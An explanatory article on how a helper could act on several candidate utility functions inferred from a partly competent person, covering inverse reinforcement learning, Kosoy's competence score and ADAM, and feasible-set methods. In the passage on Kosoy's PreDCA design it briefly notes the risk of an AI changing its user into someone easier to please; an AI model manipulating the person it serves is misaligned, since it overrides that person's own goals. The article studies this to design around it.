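# Acting on several candidate utility functions inferred from one partly competent person

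## Background: inferring what a person wants from what they do

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to work out what people want by watching what they do. They usually describe those wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person wants more. If a person always chose the best option by their own standards, a long record of their choices would rule out many utility functions but always leave more than one. Real people sometimes choose badly, so their choices fit several quite different utility functions fairly well. A human assistant or a program acting for such a person therefore has several candidate utility functions and needs a rule for acting on them.

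### Utility, expected utility and policies

Suppose a person is deciding on Saturday where to hold Sunday's family lunch. They rate a dry lunch in the garden 10, a garden lunch in the rain 0, and lunch indoors 6 whatever the weather. If the chance of a dry day is 70%, the garden has an expected utility (the average of the ratings, weighted by their probabilities) of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. That is higher than 6, so the person lays the table outside. If the chance of a dry day were below 60%, eating indoors would have the higher expected utility.

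The scale and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary. If we double each number and add 5, the three outcomes score 25, 5 and 17. The garden's expected score is now 19, against 17 for indoors, and the switch still happens at exactly 60%. Anyone writing down a utility function can choose any added constant and any positive multiplier, much as a thermometer maker can choose Celsius or Fahrenheit. The multiplier can't be negative because that would make the rained-on lunch the favourite.

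Other changes can reverse a choice even if they keep the ranking of outcomes. Squaring the original numbers gives 100, 0 and 36, so at a 50% chance of dry weather the garden now wins by 50 to 36, where it used to lose by 5 to 6. Choices under risk can therefore reveal how the gaps between outcomes compare (indoors is six tenths of the way from worst to best), but not where zero is or how big a unit is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this as measurement on an interval scale. The choice of zero and unit doesn't matter for one utility function, but adding two together is a problem because we don't know how their units compare.

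Lunch is a single choice. Over a year a person makes thousands, and many of them change which options come up later. A policy is a full account of what an agent would do in every situation it could meet, including situations that never arise: eat outside if it is dry, carry everything in if it clouds over, cancel if a child is ill. (Economists often use the word for taxes and regulations instead, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn their readers.) In the standard mathematical model each step brings a reward r, and the value of a policy is the expected sum

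r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

where β, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A steady 10 points a week with β = 0.9 adds up to 100. A reward function is therefore a way of building a utility function out of small pieces. It scores moments, and the discounted sum scores a whole history.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward. Ng and Russell (2000) presented early algorithms for the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to model how animals and people learn, and to give machines goals that nobody knew how to write down by hand. They also hoped that a reward function could describe behaviour much more briefly than a list of what to do in every situation.

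"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The problem assumed from the start that whatever the person did was the best thing they could have done.

Even with that assumption, more than one reward function fits the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. The problem also arises with nonzero rewards. Suppose an observer adds 3 points to a person's reward each time they set out for the gym and subtracts 3 each time they leave it for home. Ignoring discounting, any evening that begins and ends at home has the same total reward as before. The person's best policy is therefore unchanged, and no observer can tell the two reward functions apart by watching the person.

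Suppose the gym closes. Under the original reward function, walking to the locked door wastes effort, so the person stays at home. Under the altered one, setting out still gives 3 points, so if the walk takes away only 1, the person should still go. Rawat and Rust show more generally that reward functions that differ in this way agree on behaviour in the environment where the person was observed, but can disagree once the environment changes. This is not a rare case, because most of what a helper does is change a person's circumstances.

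Later methods relaxed the assumption that the person always chooses the best action. In the most common version, the person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen. If someone goes running on three evenings out of four and works late on the fourth, the odds are 3 to 1, and the observer infers that the value of running exceeds that of working late by about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. Rawat and Rust show that econometricians had derived nearly the same formula in a different way. Their survey also describes a system that used this approach to learn travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

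### When the person is only partly competent

The exponential formula treats mistakes as random, with small mistakes more likely than large ones. People's mistakes are more systematic than that, because people look only a limited distance ahead, overlook things and are often still learning.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a model in which the number of steps a person looks ahead varies with the situation. They compared it with a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In a simulated road crossing with 52 participants, their model predicted 65% of the actions in episodes it had not trained on, against 55% for the standard method. In a driving task with 47 participants, the figures were 72% and 63%. The reward function they inferred stayed consistent with the standard method's,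 so in these two tasks the change improved the account of how people plan more than the account of what they wanted. This may not hold in other tasks. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention whose behaviour no fitted mixture of rewards, randomness and discounting could adequately capture. Although this is only one constructed case, it shows that adjusting the reward function cannot always make up for a wrong model of how the person thinks.

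In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call assuming that a person acts near-optimally "a big limitation" when the person is still learning how to act well. Their example is a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. An observer who assumes the early choices reflect the viewer's preferences will conclude that the viewer loves romantic comedies.

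All this makes the basic ambiguity worse. Kim and colleagues note that the same behaviour can come from many pairings of a reward function with a way of planning. A person who keeps cancelling runs to stay at the office may care most about their career and be pursuing it efficiently, or may care most about their health and be bad at planning beyond the current week.

Perfect optimality is too strict a requirement for people, since nobody meets it, but it is also too lax. Vanessa Kosoy (2023) points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that for any behaviour, one can invent a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so even a falling rock would count as a perfect agent. Armstrong and Mindermann had used similar reasoning to argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals. Kosoy instead proposes a graded score that rises when a person does better on some goal than most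 alternative policies would, and falls when the goal takes a long description. A contrived goal then scores poorly, because describing it takes about as long as describing the behaviour itself.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes which goal a system is optimising from the degree to which it can be seen as optimising any goal at all. A helper needs to know both, because a person who scores modestly on every goal has given only modest evidence for any of them.

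If a person can be partly competent at pursuing a goal, several goals can fit their behavior at once. Suppose a person's behavior over the past few years fits three goals fairly well: health (U1), career (U2) and time with family (U3). Each is a candidate, a utility function the person might plausibly be pursuing. A helper has to choose one of five schedules, A to E, for the person's coming year, and a schedule that is excellent for their career may be terrible for their sleep. Declining to choose doesn't avoid the problem, because the person will still spend the year on some schedule.

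### Kosoy's proposal, and a remark about ambiguity

Kosoy met this problem while designing an AI that would infer its user's utility function and serve it, a design she first called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) and later Physicalist Superimitation. The AI would consider many hypotheses about the world it is in and look for agents under each one. It would identify the user by the tight causal loop between them, in which the user reads what the AI prints and the AI sees what the user does. It would discard any hypothesis with no user or with several. It would infer a utility function from the user's policy as it stood before the AI had any influence, which removes the incentive to change the user into someone easier to please. In the simplest version, it would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility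 function of each hypothesis's own user. Kosoy uses "superimitation" to mean pursuing the same goals as the user, but much better. The design is still an informal sketch. She told the interviewer Will Petillo that she wants her theory of agents to cover humans partly so that it can make this kind of value learning precise.

Her first outline already allowed for users who are not perfect agents. She suspected that when a user's competence is finite, their behaviour leaves the utility function "somewhat ambiguous". She thought an arbitrary choice would probably resolve this, or perhaps "a risk-averse method", meaning a rule that gives special weight to how badly an option might turn out, but she took the question no further. An arbitrary choice is fine if the remaining candidates all recommend much the same thing, as two versions of "stay healthy" might. It looks much worse for U1, U2 and U3,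 where it would decide whether someone spends the year pursuing a promotion or getting enough sleep again.

Kosoy (2023) is more worried. She writes that one can presumably infer a person's utility function more or less perfectly only as their competence grows without limit, and at that limit the person is already doing as well as possible and doesn't need a helper. Short of the limit, errors in the inference might cancel whatever the helper gains by planning better. She suggests giving the AI an advantage, such as the ability to run computations faster than the user can. This increases the possible gain but doesn't help determine which goal the AI should pursue, and if anything, a stronger planner does more harm when it pursues the wrong candidate.

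Some critics reject the project of inferring utility functions because they think people are too irrational to have them. Kosoy is unconvinced because people who learn they have been irrational tend to change what they do. This suggests, she argues, that the lapse came from limited time, limited information or noise rather than from what they wanted. That seems right for someone who misjudges the chance of rain, but it is harder to believe of someone who has known for ten years that they work too late and still does.

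### Ignorance, indecision and division

The spread across U1, U2 and U3 could have more than one cause, and the cause affects what a helper should do about it.

The helper may be left with several candidate utility functions only because it has seen too little of the person. Suppose the person has put health first for years and would say so if asked, but the helper has only watched them during one frantic spring with a deadline. Watching them for a few ordinary months would narrow the range of candidates, and so would asking them directly.

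A person may not have settled some of their preferences. Someone who has never been offered a job abroad may never have weighed one against dinner with their children. The film viewer is a mild case of this. In the model that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, the viewer already has true tastes and is discovering them. They prove that if the viewer's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, an observer can keep up by assuming that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. However, no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards behind those choices. The job abroad may be a harder case, because the person may have no existing preference to discover and may form one only while deciding. A helper who asks about it would then be prompting a decision, and the wording of the question could sway it.

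Suppose a person books a run every morning and cancels it every evening to finish some work, and would defend either choice if asked at the time. Further observation makes the pattern clearer but doesn't settle which choice the person prefers. Kosoy has considered whether a human being might be several agents, or one agent whose preferences shift over time. She accepts that the theory may need to be extended to cover such cases, but she thinks the parts might cooperate well enough to behave as one agent, and she would rather see how far the simple model goes first. If the parts do cooperate, a single utility function describes the person, and the helper still has to find it. Otherwise, the weights on U1, U2 and U3 can't be just the probabilities that each is the true goal, and a helper who acts on the most likely one favors one part of the person over the others.

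## How a graded competence score produces weighted candidates

Kosoy measures competence by comparing what a person does with what they might have done instead. Suppose a person has four free evenings and spends each one either running or working, which allows 16 patterns. They run on three evenings and work on one. If their goal is to run as often as possible, five of the 16 patterns do at least as well as theirs (the four with three runs and the one with four). If their goal is to work as often as possible, 15 of the 16 do at least as well. The small share for running is some evidence that the person wants to run, but the large share for working is almost no evidence that they want to work, since nearly any pattern would have served that goal at least as well.

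### From scores to weights

The competence score turns that share into a number of bits:

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[E(U|π′) ≥ E(U|G)]

Here G is the person's policy, U is the utility function under test, and π′ is an alternative policy drawn at random from a fixed distribution of baseline policies. E(U|π′) and E(U|G) are the expected utilities of following each policy, given some beliefs about the world. The probability Pr[…], called the optimality fraction, is the fraction of baseline policies that do at least as well as the person's. The score rises by one bit each time this fraction halves, so the week above scores 1.7 bits for running and 0.1 for working. The score depends only on how U ranks the policies, so the arbitrary zero and unit of U don't affect it.

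Kosoy's weights combine the score with a preference for simple goals:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[E(U|π′) ≥ E(U|G)] = 2^(g(G|U) − K(U))

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". To get the weights, one calculates the right-hand side for every candidate and divides each result by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. Each extra bit of competence doubles a candidate's weight, and each extra bit of description length halves it. Kosoy has described this exact formula as her best guess after a short time's thought. She is more confident in the definition of g.

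Suppose health (U1), career (U2) and family time (U3) take equally long to describe, so that K cancels. The table compares two people who do equally well on career and family time but differ on health.

| Candidate | Highly competent person: fraction | Score | Weight | Middling person: fraction | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1, health | 1/1024 | 10 bits | 98.8% | 1/16 | 4 bits | 4/7 |
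| U2, career | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.8% | 1/8 | 3 bits | 2/7 |
| U3, family time | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.4% | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/7 |

For the middling person, the inverse fractions are 16, 8 and 4, which add up to 28, so health gets a weight of 16/28, or 4/7. For the highly competent person, they are 1024, 8 and 4, which add up to 1036. The two serve their careers equally well, but career has 37 times as much weight for the middling person because that person has given less evidence for health.

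The assumption of equal description lengths matters much more for the middling person than for the highly competent one. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and changing the language can shift it by a constant. Suppose another reasonable language describes career in two fewer bits. The middling person's weights become 31%, 62% and 8%, and career overtakes health. The highly competent person's weights become 96.6%, 3.0% and 0.4%, and a helper would hardly notice the change.

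### What the weights assume

The formula looks like Bayes' rule, with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior probability of a goal and 1/fraction as the likelihood, which is the probability of the person's behaviour if they have that goal. But a likelihood has to add up to 1 over everything the person might do, and it isn't obvious that 1/fraction can. It can in one simple case, though the derivation is this report's own, not Kosoy's.

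Take N equally likely baseline policies and a utility function that ranks them without ties. The policy in place r has an optimality fraction of r/N, so its 1/fraction is N/r. Adding this up over all the policies gives

N/1 + N/2 + … + N/N = N × H_N

where H_N, the harmonic number, is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Another utility function without ties would put the policies in a different order, but the total would be the same. Dividing by the total gives a proper likelihood: a person with goal U follows the policy in place r with probability 1/(r × H_N). H_N is the same for every candidate, so it cancels, and Bayes' rule gives exactly Kosoy's weights.

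With 1,024 policies, H_N is about 7.5, and the weights assume a person who follows the very best policy with probability 13%, one of the best 32 with probability 54%, and one of the worst 512 with probability 9%. First place, places 2 to 3, places 4 to 7 and so on have roughly equal probabilities, so the helper starts out thinking that a person is about as likely to have three bits of competence as eight. Unlike the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning, Kosoy's weights use only the ranking, not how much worse one action is than another, and need no setting for how erratic the person is.

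The doubtful part, I think most people would agree on reflection, is that the same curve applies to every goal.

People with a manager and deadlines may pursue a career much more effectively than they pursue sleep. For someone like that, the formula overstates how much a mediocre health record counts against the hypothesis that they value health.

Kosoy's formula matches Bayes' rule exactly only when a goal ranks no two policies equally. If a goal ranks all N policies equally, every fraction is 1, and the values of 1/fraction add up to N instead of N × H_N. Most real goals fall between no ties and all ties, since health, for example, doesn't depend on which email a person answers first. Bayes' rule requires dividing each candidate's 1/fraction by that candidate's own total. Kosoy's formula omits this step, so it underweights goals with many ties by a factor of at most H_N. For a million policies,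 H_N is about 14, or just under four bits, which is as much as the middling person's whole score on health.

The totals also change when the baseline gives policies unequal probabilities, as Kosoy's does by favouring policies with short programs. Suppose there are only two policies, with baseline probabilities of 90% and 10%. Weighting each 1/fraction by its policy's probability gives a total of 1.1 if the common policy is the better one and 1.9 if the rare one is. The formula therefore gives more weight to goals that only unusual policies serve well, in this case by less than one bit.

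### How high a score has to be

Because the weights always add up to 1, they look equally meaningful for a person with clear goals and for one who acts at random. To tell the two people apart, a helper has to look at the weights before dividing them by their total and ask how large they would be by chance. The following bound is also original to this reference.

Pick one of N equally likely policies at random. For any one utility function, the average of 1/fraction is the total from before divided by N, which is H_N without ties and less with them. The undivided weight of each candidate is 2^(−K(U)) times its 1/fraction, so the expected sum over all candidates is at most

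H_N × (sum of 2^(−K(U)) over all U) ≤ H_N

The last step holds because, in the standard definition of K, no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of 2^(−K(U)) at or below 1. H_N is about ln N + 0.58, so it grows very slowly with N. A true goal has an undivided weight of 2^(g − K(U)) and stands out only if this weight is well above H_N. With a million policies, g has to exceed K(U) by about four bits for the weight to reach H_N, the chance level. At most one random policy in ten has a total weight above ten times H_N, so a helper who wants that much assurance needs g to be three bits higher.

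The middling person's best score is four bits, and no program that defines health could be that short. Even the highly competent person's ten bits would be too few to single out health among all the goals a computer could describe. A utility function that rates every outcome the same scores zero bits but has a very short program, so it would outweigh health for both people. The weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 make sense only if the helper already has reason to think that the person wants one of these three things, perhaps because the person has said so.

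Longer observation can turn modest competence, such as being right three times out of four, into strong evidence of a goal. Suppose someone runs on 274 of a year's 365 evenings and works on the rest, and every pattern of evenings is equally likely in the baseline. Their competence score for the goal of running as often as possible is about 73 bits. The chance level adds eight bits to the requirement, so the goal stands out if its description is clearly shorter than 65 bits, or roughly eight characters of text. Ten years at the same rate would give nearly 700 bits and raise the chance level by only three.

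### Goals that fit any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong argued that no amount of observation is enough to infer a person's reward function. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, with all its biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation rules out no reward function.

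The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, and their main result is that this doesn't work either. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest.

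One can also reverse both parts of a sensible explanation. If a person wants health and plans fairly well, one can say that they want illness and plan in exactly the opposite way. Both explanations fit the same behaviour, and the reversed one is only slightly longer.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the explanation we would call reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include the size of that difference. This half of the argument is a conjecture. A person's behaviour is complicated, and the shortest program that produces it might use a sensible goal and a set of biases. Even then, reversing both the goal and the planner would give an explanation of similar length, so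 simplicity alone could not decide between the two.

The utility function "do exactly what I do" gets a high competence score. Kosoy addresses this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* by penalizing long descriptions, which cancels the high score. A utility function that values health can do better, because a short description of health may account for a long list of choices.

The score depends on the baseline distribution over policies. A rock does nothing in every situation, and "do nothing" is a very short goal. If all policies are equally likely, hardly any of them match the rock, so it gets an enormous score and looks highly competent. Kosoy's baseline favours short programs such as "do nothing", so a fair share of the baseline matches the rock and its score is small. Equal probabilities make the weights agree exactly with Bayes' rule, but they also give the rock a high competence score.

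The score also deals with the reversed goal. The middling person beats 15 out of 16 baseline policies on health, so about 15 out of 16 do at least as well as they do on illness, which gives illness a score of 0.1 bits. But this assumes that people tend to do better than chance at what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong call this kind of assumption normative, meaning that it cannot come from observation alone, and they hope that a few such assumptions will be enough to infer the rest. Kosoy's proposal can be read as one attempt to supply them. The assumption is reasonable for most people most of the time, but it fails for someone who is reliably bad at what they care about most. If a person longs for sleep but keeps themselves awake every night, the formula will give sleep a low score.

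### Keeping only the best-fitting goals

Kosoy later proposed a different measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). When the person's beliefs are known, it is

g₀(π) = max over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)]

where π is the person's policy and the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on U. For each goal, one finds the shortest program that would match the person's performance and subtracts the length of the goal. A high result means that matching the person takes a long program even though their goal is short. The full version also searches over the person's beliefs and charges for the length of those. Other graded measures exist, including the one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which adapts a maximum-entropy method from inverse reinforcement learning.

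ADAM was designed to measure how much of an agent something is, but it also picks out goals. Kosoy suggests that the natural candidates are the utility functions that reach the maximum or come close to it. For the highly competent person, this agrees with the weights because health is seven bits ahead. For the middling person, if the description lengths are equal and the competence scores stand in for ADAM's first term, the goals are spaced one bit apart. Keeping only the maximum selects health, a one-bit margin adds career, and a two-bit margin also adds family time. Kosoy doesn't fix a margin, and the rule doesn't specify how much each surviving goal should count. The weights avoid a cut-off but treat small differences in bits as meaningful.

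The two approaches are closely related. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists two variants of ADAM that use the optimality fraction. One is in effect the logarithm of the largest undivided weight, and the other is the logarithm of the sum of the undivided weights. Kosoy leaves open whether all three measures agree up to a constant. She also conjectures that the policies a random process produces will have, on average, ADAM scores no higher than roughly the length of the process's description, which resembles the chance level above.

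No computable policy can have an ADAM score much higher than its own description length, so Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the programming language shifts the score by at most a constant, which hardly matters if the score is 700 bits but could matter a great deal if it is 4. She therefore expects the inferred goal to be stable only for strongly agentic policies. Even for perfect agents, her first conjecture about how far behaviour determines the goal turned out to be false.

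Beliefs cause a further ambiguity. A person who never insures their house may not care about losing it, or may think that fires never happen. Kosoy notes that changing the beliefs and the utility function together can leave the decision problem the same, so an observer who knows neither should try to recover only their product.

A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised a more serious problem: a very short program can search through an enormous number of plans and pick the best. It would pursue its goal very well and still get a low ADAM score, because a short program matches its performance. Kosoy agreed and said she regards this version as a toy model. A realistic one would count the computing time a policy needs as well as its length. The same correction would matter for people, because their skill often lies in working out what to do.

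### The improvement dilemma

Kosoy points out that most inverse reinforcement learning aims only to match the person, or to beat them by being less erratic. She aims higher, which raises the dilemma already mentioned, that the inference is exact only for someone who needs no help.

The gap between what a person does and what would be best for their inferred goal gives a helper room to improve things, but it may also be a sign that the inferred goal is wrong. The runner's 73 bits are strong evidence, yet they run on only three evenings in four, so a helper could add 91 runs a year. These runs would be an improvement if the runner wants to run as often as possible. But they may want to run three evenings in four and rest their knees on the others, in which case the extra runs would risk injury. This second goal scores within a bit of the first and takes only a little longer to describe.

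A high score can reduce this problem without removing it, because a long and varied record may make it possible to tell the two goals apart. If the person also skips runs when their knees feel fine and a deadline is near, rest is a less likely explanation.

The odds are much worse for the middling person. If one of the three candidates is the true goal, a helper that pursues only health has a 3/7 chance of pursuing the wrong one. On average, it does more good than harm only if the harm when it is wrong is less than 4/3 of the benefit when it is right.

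## Which disagreements between candidates matter

A helper that pursues the wrong candidate does harm only if the right one would have led to a different choice. Two friends can disagree about why someone likes the seaside and still book that person the same hotel. Before deciding how to combine its candidates, a helper should find out which of their differences would change its choice.

Two versions of health that differ only in zero point and unit, like the two sets of lunch ratings, never lead to different choices, so they count as one candidate.

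Other differences change choices only in situations the person has never faced. Suppose two candidate measures of health give the same scores to sleep, exercise and diet, but a year of night shifts is slightly harmful under one and ruinous under the other. The person has always worked days, which both measures score higher, so their past choices fit both equally well. The difference would matter if the employer closed the day shift and the person had to choose between working nights and losing the job.

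The remaining differences create a conflict in the current choice. The schedule that is best for health ends work at five, while the one that is best for career includes two late evenings a week for extra projects. The person can't follow both schedules for the year.

### Harmless for one purpose, harmful for another

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this sorting into a test. Partial identifiability means that several reward functions fit the evidence equally well, however much of it there is. Let f(R) be the evidence that a person with reward function R would produce, and g(R) the thing the helper wants to work out, such as the best schedule. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

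f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, all the reward functions that the evidence cannot tell apart have to lead to the same answer.

If circumstances stay the same and the helper only needs a best policy, an unlimited amount of almost any kind of evidence is enough. The exception is faultless comparisons, such as "this week was better than that one", which show the order of the weeks but not how much better one is than another. Choices under risk depend on those differences. A person who sometimes picks the worse week can be more informative, provided their mistakes follow the exponential formula, because the rate of mistakes shows how close the two weeks are in value.

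Watching an optimal person tells an observer less about their reward function than almost any other kind of evidence does. It barely constrains the rewards in situations the person never enters, ruling out only those that would have made going there the better choice. If the person's record shows no night shifts, for example, the observer can limit how much the person might like them, but not how much they might hate them.

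Disagreements between candidates matter much more when the helper changes the odds. Suppose half of all evening classes lead to a new friend and half to a quiet evening at the back of the room, and the person's choices imply that a class is worth 3 points on average. A friend could be worth 6 and the quiet evening 0, or a friend could be worth −2 and the quiet evening 8. A helper that guarantees a new friend would be giving the person 6 points or taking away 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's new odds differ from its old ones, a reward function can be found that fits all the old behaviour and gives that action any chosen expected value. The proof requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out, as they do for most people.

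### The uniqueness conjecture

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers an agent with known beliefs and an infinite ADAM score, whose policy is the best possible for some computable utility function. She didn't expect to recover even this agent's utility function exactly, since a few small changes to the rewards may leave the best policy unchanged. Her weaker conjecture is that if one policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, U and V, then around any possible history V equals U times a positive multiplier, plus a constant. "Around" means among all histories that share a long enough beginning with that one, and the multiplier may change from one neighbourhood to the next.

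A reader asked about changing U slightly in situations far from anything the agent does. In the board game Go, scoring some weird position −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and gave a more drastic counterexample, in which V is 0 for every history that follows a particular action the agent never takes and equals U everywhere else. Utilities in her setting run from 0 to 1, so the change cannot make the untaken action better, and the old policy stays optimal. For someone who never gambles, V could rate every life that includes a bet at zero, even one that ends in a long and healthy old age.

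She suggested four repairs:

- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes, not on what it does.
- Allow only reward functions that depend on what can still happen, not on how the agent got there.
- Compare U and V only along histories that the agent's policy produces. She doubted that this would be enough for a helper that is supposed to do better than the agent.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after moves it would never make. She didn't know how to extend this to agents with finite scores, which would include every human being.

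The first repair soon ran into a second counterexample. Imagine an agent that has a good or a bad day every day and cares only about k, the number of good days before the first bad one. Let U = 1 − 2^(−k) and V = 1 − 3^(−k). The agent has two actions and is 75% sure that the first always brings a good day and the second always a bad one. After n good days, the second action leaves U short of 1 by at least ¾ × 2^(−n) on average, even if the other 25% of cases go as well as possible. The first leaves it short by at most ⅝ × 2^(−n) on average. For V, the figures are ¾ × 3^(−n) and ½ × 3^(−n). The first action is therefore best every day under both functions. But V isn't a rescaled copy of U near an endless run of good days, because when k = n, V's shortfall from 1 must be multiplied by (3/2)^n to match U's, and that multiplier changes with n.

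The difference between U and V would show if someone offered this agent a new choice between a certain run of two good days and a gamble with a 60% chance of an endless run and a 40% chance of a run of one. The gamble scores higher under U (0.80 against 0.75), while the certain run scores higher under V (0.89 against 0.87). A helper able to arrange such a gamble would need to know which function was right, and couldn't learn that from the agent's perfect record.

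This agent has a very simple policy (always take the first action), so its ADAM score is small, not infinite. The reader who found the example suspected that the same problem arises at infinite scores but had no example with an infinite score, and Kosoy thinks other versions of the conjecture might still be true. Even so, several candidate utility functions can remain for an agent that was perfectly competent at everything it had the chance to do.

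### The feasible set of an imperfect person

Some researchers therefore describe the whole feasible set, the set of all reward functions consistent with the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write J^π(r) for the expected total reward of the person's policy π under reward function r, and J*(r) for the most that any policy could get. The feasible set of an optimal person is

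{r : J^π(r) = J*(r)}

and that of a person who is at most t short of optimal is

{r : J^π(r) ≥ J*(r) − t}

Raising t lowers the bar and changes nothing else, so every reward function that passed before still passes. The set can only grow.

Suppose a person goes running when they could have worked. Let running be worth x and working y, both between 0 and 1, so that each possible reward function is a point in a square. If the choice was optimal, x is at least y, which leaves half the square. If the person may have fallen short of optimal by up to 0.2, y can exceed x by that much, and 68% of the square remains. With a possible shortfall of up to 0.5, 87.5% remains, and with one of up to 1, the choice rules out nothing.

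The allowance t is meaningful only on a fixed scale. If x and y ran from 0 to 0.1 instead, no choice could lose more than 0.1, and an allowance of 0.2 would make every reward function feasible. A feasible set also gives its members no weights, so a reward function under which the person's choice was ideal counts the same as one under which the loss was just within t.

Lazzati and Metelli object that a single reward function that leads to a different answer is enough to fail the test of Skalse and colleagues, even when little is at stake. They instead measure how much a choice would lose if a given member of the set were the true reward function, and pick the choice whose largest possible loss is smallest. A helper that rejects this cautious rule can still use the measurement. If the health and career candidates rank different schedules first, but both schedules score almost equally under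 each candidate, the helper can ignore the disagreement.

### Learning from several imperfect people

A second person can shrink the set even if they are worse at the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-action example like the one above and adds someone who takes the other action and loses at most a known amount by doing so. If the runner is optimal and a friend who works instead loses at most 0.2, then x is between y and y + 0.2. That leaves 18% of the square, whereas a friend who also went running would have left it at 50%.

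*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied foresight) assumes that several people share a goal and that each falls short of the best result by no more than a declared amount. The true reward function then lies in everyone's feasible set, so the paper takes the intersection of these sets. If the runner and the worker may each be 0.2 short, each alone leaves 68% of the square, but together they leave only the 36% where x and y differ by at most 0.2.

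Adding a person never enlarges the intersection. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if the newcomer's declared shortfall is smaller than the share of time they spend on actions nobody else had tried, divided by the number of actions the others had tried. Here an action means a particular action in a particular situation, and rewards are scaled to add up to 1. If the others had tried ten actions and the newcomer spends half their time on new ones, the intersection shrinks for any declared shortfall below 0.05.

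Kim and colleagues also give two guarantees about how close the intersection comes to the feasible set of an optimal person. They measure the gap as the largest amount by which optimal behaviour could fall short under any reward function in the intersection. If some mixture of the observed people behaves almost optimally, the gap is at most the mixture's distance from the optimum plus its declared shortfall. This is expected, since nearly optimal people are nearly as informative as optimal ones.

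The other guarantee can hold even if nobody behaves near-optimally. Each seriously wrong reward function must make at least one person look less competent than their declared limit allows, which rules that function out. For this to happen, the person must already be close to the limit under a correct reward function, and switching to the wrong one must widen the gap between their behaviour and optimal behaviour. A finite number of people can be enough. But generous limits exclude very few reward functions, and a limit set too strictly can exclude a correct one.

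The team tested both cases on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that jump to another square. In one series, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each knew only one portal, different from everyone else's. The comparison method fitted the exponential formula to everyone's data at once. The figures show how far truly optimal behaviour falls short under the inferred reward function, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

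| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Exponential formula | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Exponential formula | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second series, everyone was bad at the task, and adding nineteen more people hardly improved the results of the exponential formula, which gives high rewards to whatever people do often, including their mistakes. A test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, had a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and called the other four incorrectly. The intersection method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The exponential formula averaged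 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

The team picked the reward function in the set that put the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline policy, and these results depend partly on that choice. They also had to supply the declared shortfalls, which they suggest tuning when the true values are unknown.

### One person in many circumstances

A helper that serves one person has only one demonstrator, but it may have seen that person in different circumstances, such as in two jobs, on parental leave, with a broken leg, and during a summer when the office closed at four.

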